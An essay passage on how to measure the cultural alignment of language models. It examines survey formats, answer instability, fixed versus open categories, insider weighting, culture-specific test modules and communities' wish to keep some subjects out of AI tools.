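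One proposed solution is to let models answer freely. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models ten World Values Survey questions and Hofstede's 24 questions, and had them answer as people from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. They used four formats: the original options, the options reversed, an open question that required a clear stance, and one that invited free expression. On the World Values Survey questions in English, the original format gave the best exact match in only a third of comparisons. The researchers conclude that models show stronger cultural alignment in less constrained formats.

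The evidence for that conclusion is weak. On the partial-credit score, the two open formats out of the four tested came out best in 10 of the 15 English comparisons, where chance would give seven or eight. The Bengali results also seem to contain a copying error, because the figures for three formats repeat the English figures for neighbouring formats.

Reversing the options had a clearer effect, lowering GPT-4o's partial-credit score for Bangladesh from 85 to 62 in English. But the open questions covered the same subjects as the closed ones, and GPT-4o converted most of the free answers back into the survey's options. The open formats therefore let models answer differently without adding topics.

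Khan and colleagues found similar instability. Reversing the options, or asking for an option's words instead of its number, often changed models' answers by more than the spread between countries. When models chose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite values, asking for reasons first shifted their preferences between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. A developer could therefore mistake an effect of the format for an effect of culture. The researchers don't consider such tests fundamentally invalid, but recommend that evaluators publish their plans before running them.

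Newer models have replaced the ones tested in both experiments and may answer more consistently. More consistent answers would make scores on the listed topics more trustworthy but would not reveal the missing topics. A model that answers closed questions correctly may also still fail to apply that knowledge when it writes, as the mistakes in the TALES stories showed.

### What fixed categories are good for

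The best argument for a fixed list is that researchers can compare cultures or models, or follow them over time, only if the questions stay the same. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that this keeps surveys attractive, but they think the comparisons lose nuance.

If the developer of the 90% model added questions on all the missing concerns and weighted them correctly, the reported score would drop to 82% although the model had not changed. Anyone looking at a chart of scores would think the model had got worse. If another developer kept the old list, its model could seem better only because it was tested on easier questions.

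Developers should therefore test models on both the old list and the new one for at least one generation of models, and publish both scores. A fixed list is useful for checking whether a model has improved on the same questions. It becomes misleading only when a developer presents the result as alignment with a whole culture.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is an open category for whatever doesn't fit, as long as developers report what people put in it. If a fifth of insiders' answers end up there, the list needs more headings. Most of the work is reading and sorting the answers by hand.

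Some newer tests use free text throughout. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's own comments into separate claims and checks how many of those claims models express. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' writing with individual people's responses and needs no predefined categories. But someone still has to choose the subjects that people and models write about.

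Letting insiders add concerns before the list is final is more expensive, since it requires recruitment, interviews in local languages and a second group to check the result. It also delays writing the questions. Automation can reduce only part of the cost. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well people would feel represented, and the model ranking based on its predictions correlated 0.88 with the human ranking. But Gemini's predictions relied on views that people had already written, so they could help test a new model but not find a missing view.

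Weights from insiders require a reasonably large sample, and they can underrepresent minorities, because a concern that matters to only 2% of people will get very little weight. A developer can publish one score with equal weights and another with insider weights, which takes almost no extra work once the data exist. If the scores differ greatly, the developer should find out which topics cause the gap before choosing between models.

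Some concerns need a separate module for each culture. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that using the same headings everywhere imposes an outsider's view, citing a test that asks what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving. They wrote a test for a single culture and found it better at distinguishing models specialised for that culture from other models. This is encouraging, but as with AdAEM, a question that separates models well may matter little to insiders. Each module also needs its own authors and upkeep.

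### A right to keep a subject out

Communities may also want to keep a subject off the list. A large minority in each of the 13 countries that Google surveyed had such "redlines", and AlKhamissi and colleagues warn against taking cultural knowledge without consent or compensation. If developers respect these wishes, their models will cover less, and users may get no answer to some questions. Many people might accept that, since participants in the Google survey considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result.

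Coverage conflicts with a community's wish to keep a sacred rite private, because to test a model on the rite, a developer has to write down questions about it and the correct answers. These become part of a dataset that others may copy or use for training. If a community withholds concerns that carry 10% of the weight, coverage can't exceed 90%, and a developer trying to raise it has a reason to press the community to disclose them.

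One solution is to calculate coverage only over the concerns that a community has agreed to share, and to report the proportion withheld separately. The community would have to keep the record of what it withholds, because a developer could otherwise label any embarrassing gap "withheld". Sometimes even the name of a subject is sensitive. Van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed map of cultural sensitivities could help someone create targeted disinformation.

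It is also hard to decide who holds the right. Van Liemt and colleagues suggest regional settings that would make a model more or less likely to refuse, depending on the user's location. But 35% of the Japanese respondents said that some of their culture should never appear in AI tools, 30% disagreed and the rest were unsure, so a national setting would override many people either way. A community's leaders might also want to keep out a subject that some members badly need to ask about. For example, a young woman might be worried about a rite that her family expects her to undergo.

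Distinguishing between performing something and giving information about it would help. A model could refuse to compose a prayer but still explain who says it and when, or refuse to describe a secret rite but tell the young woman where to find help. Developers would have to ask communities about each kind of use separately. The Google survey asked only whether parts of a culture should never be "represented", so we can't tell from its results how many people would object to an explanation as well as an imitation.
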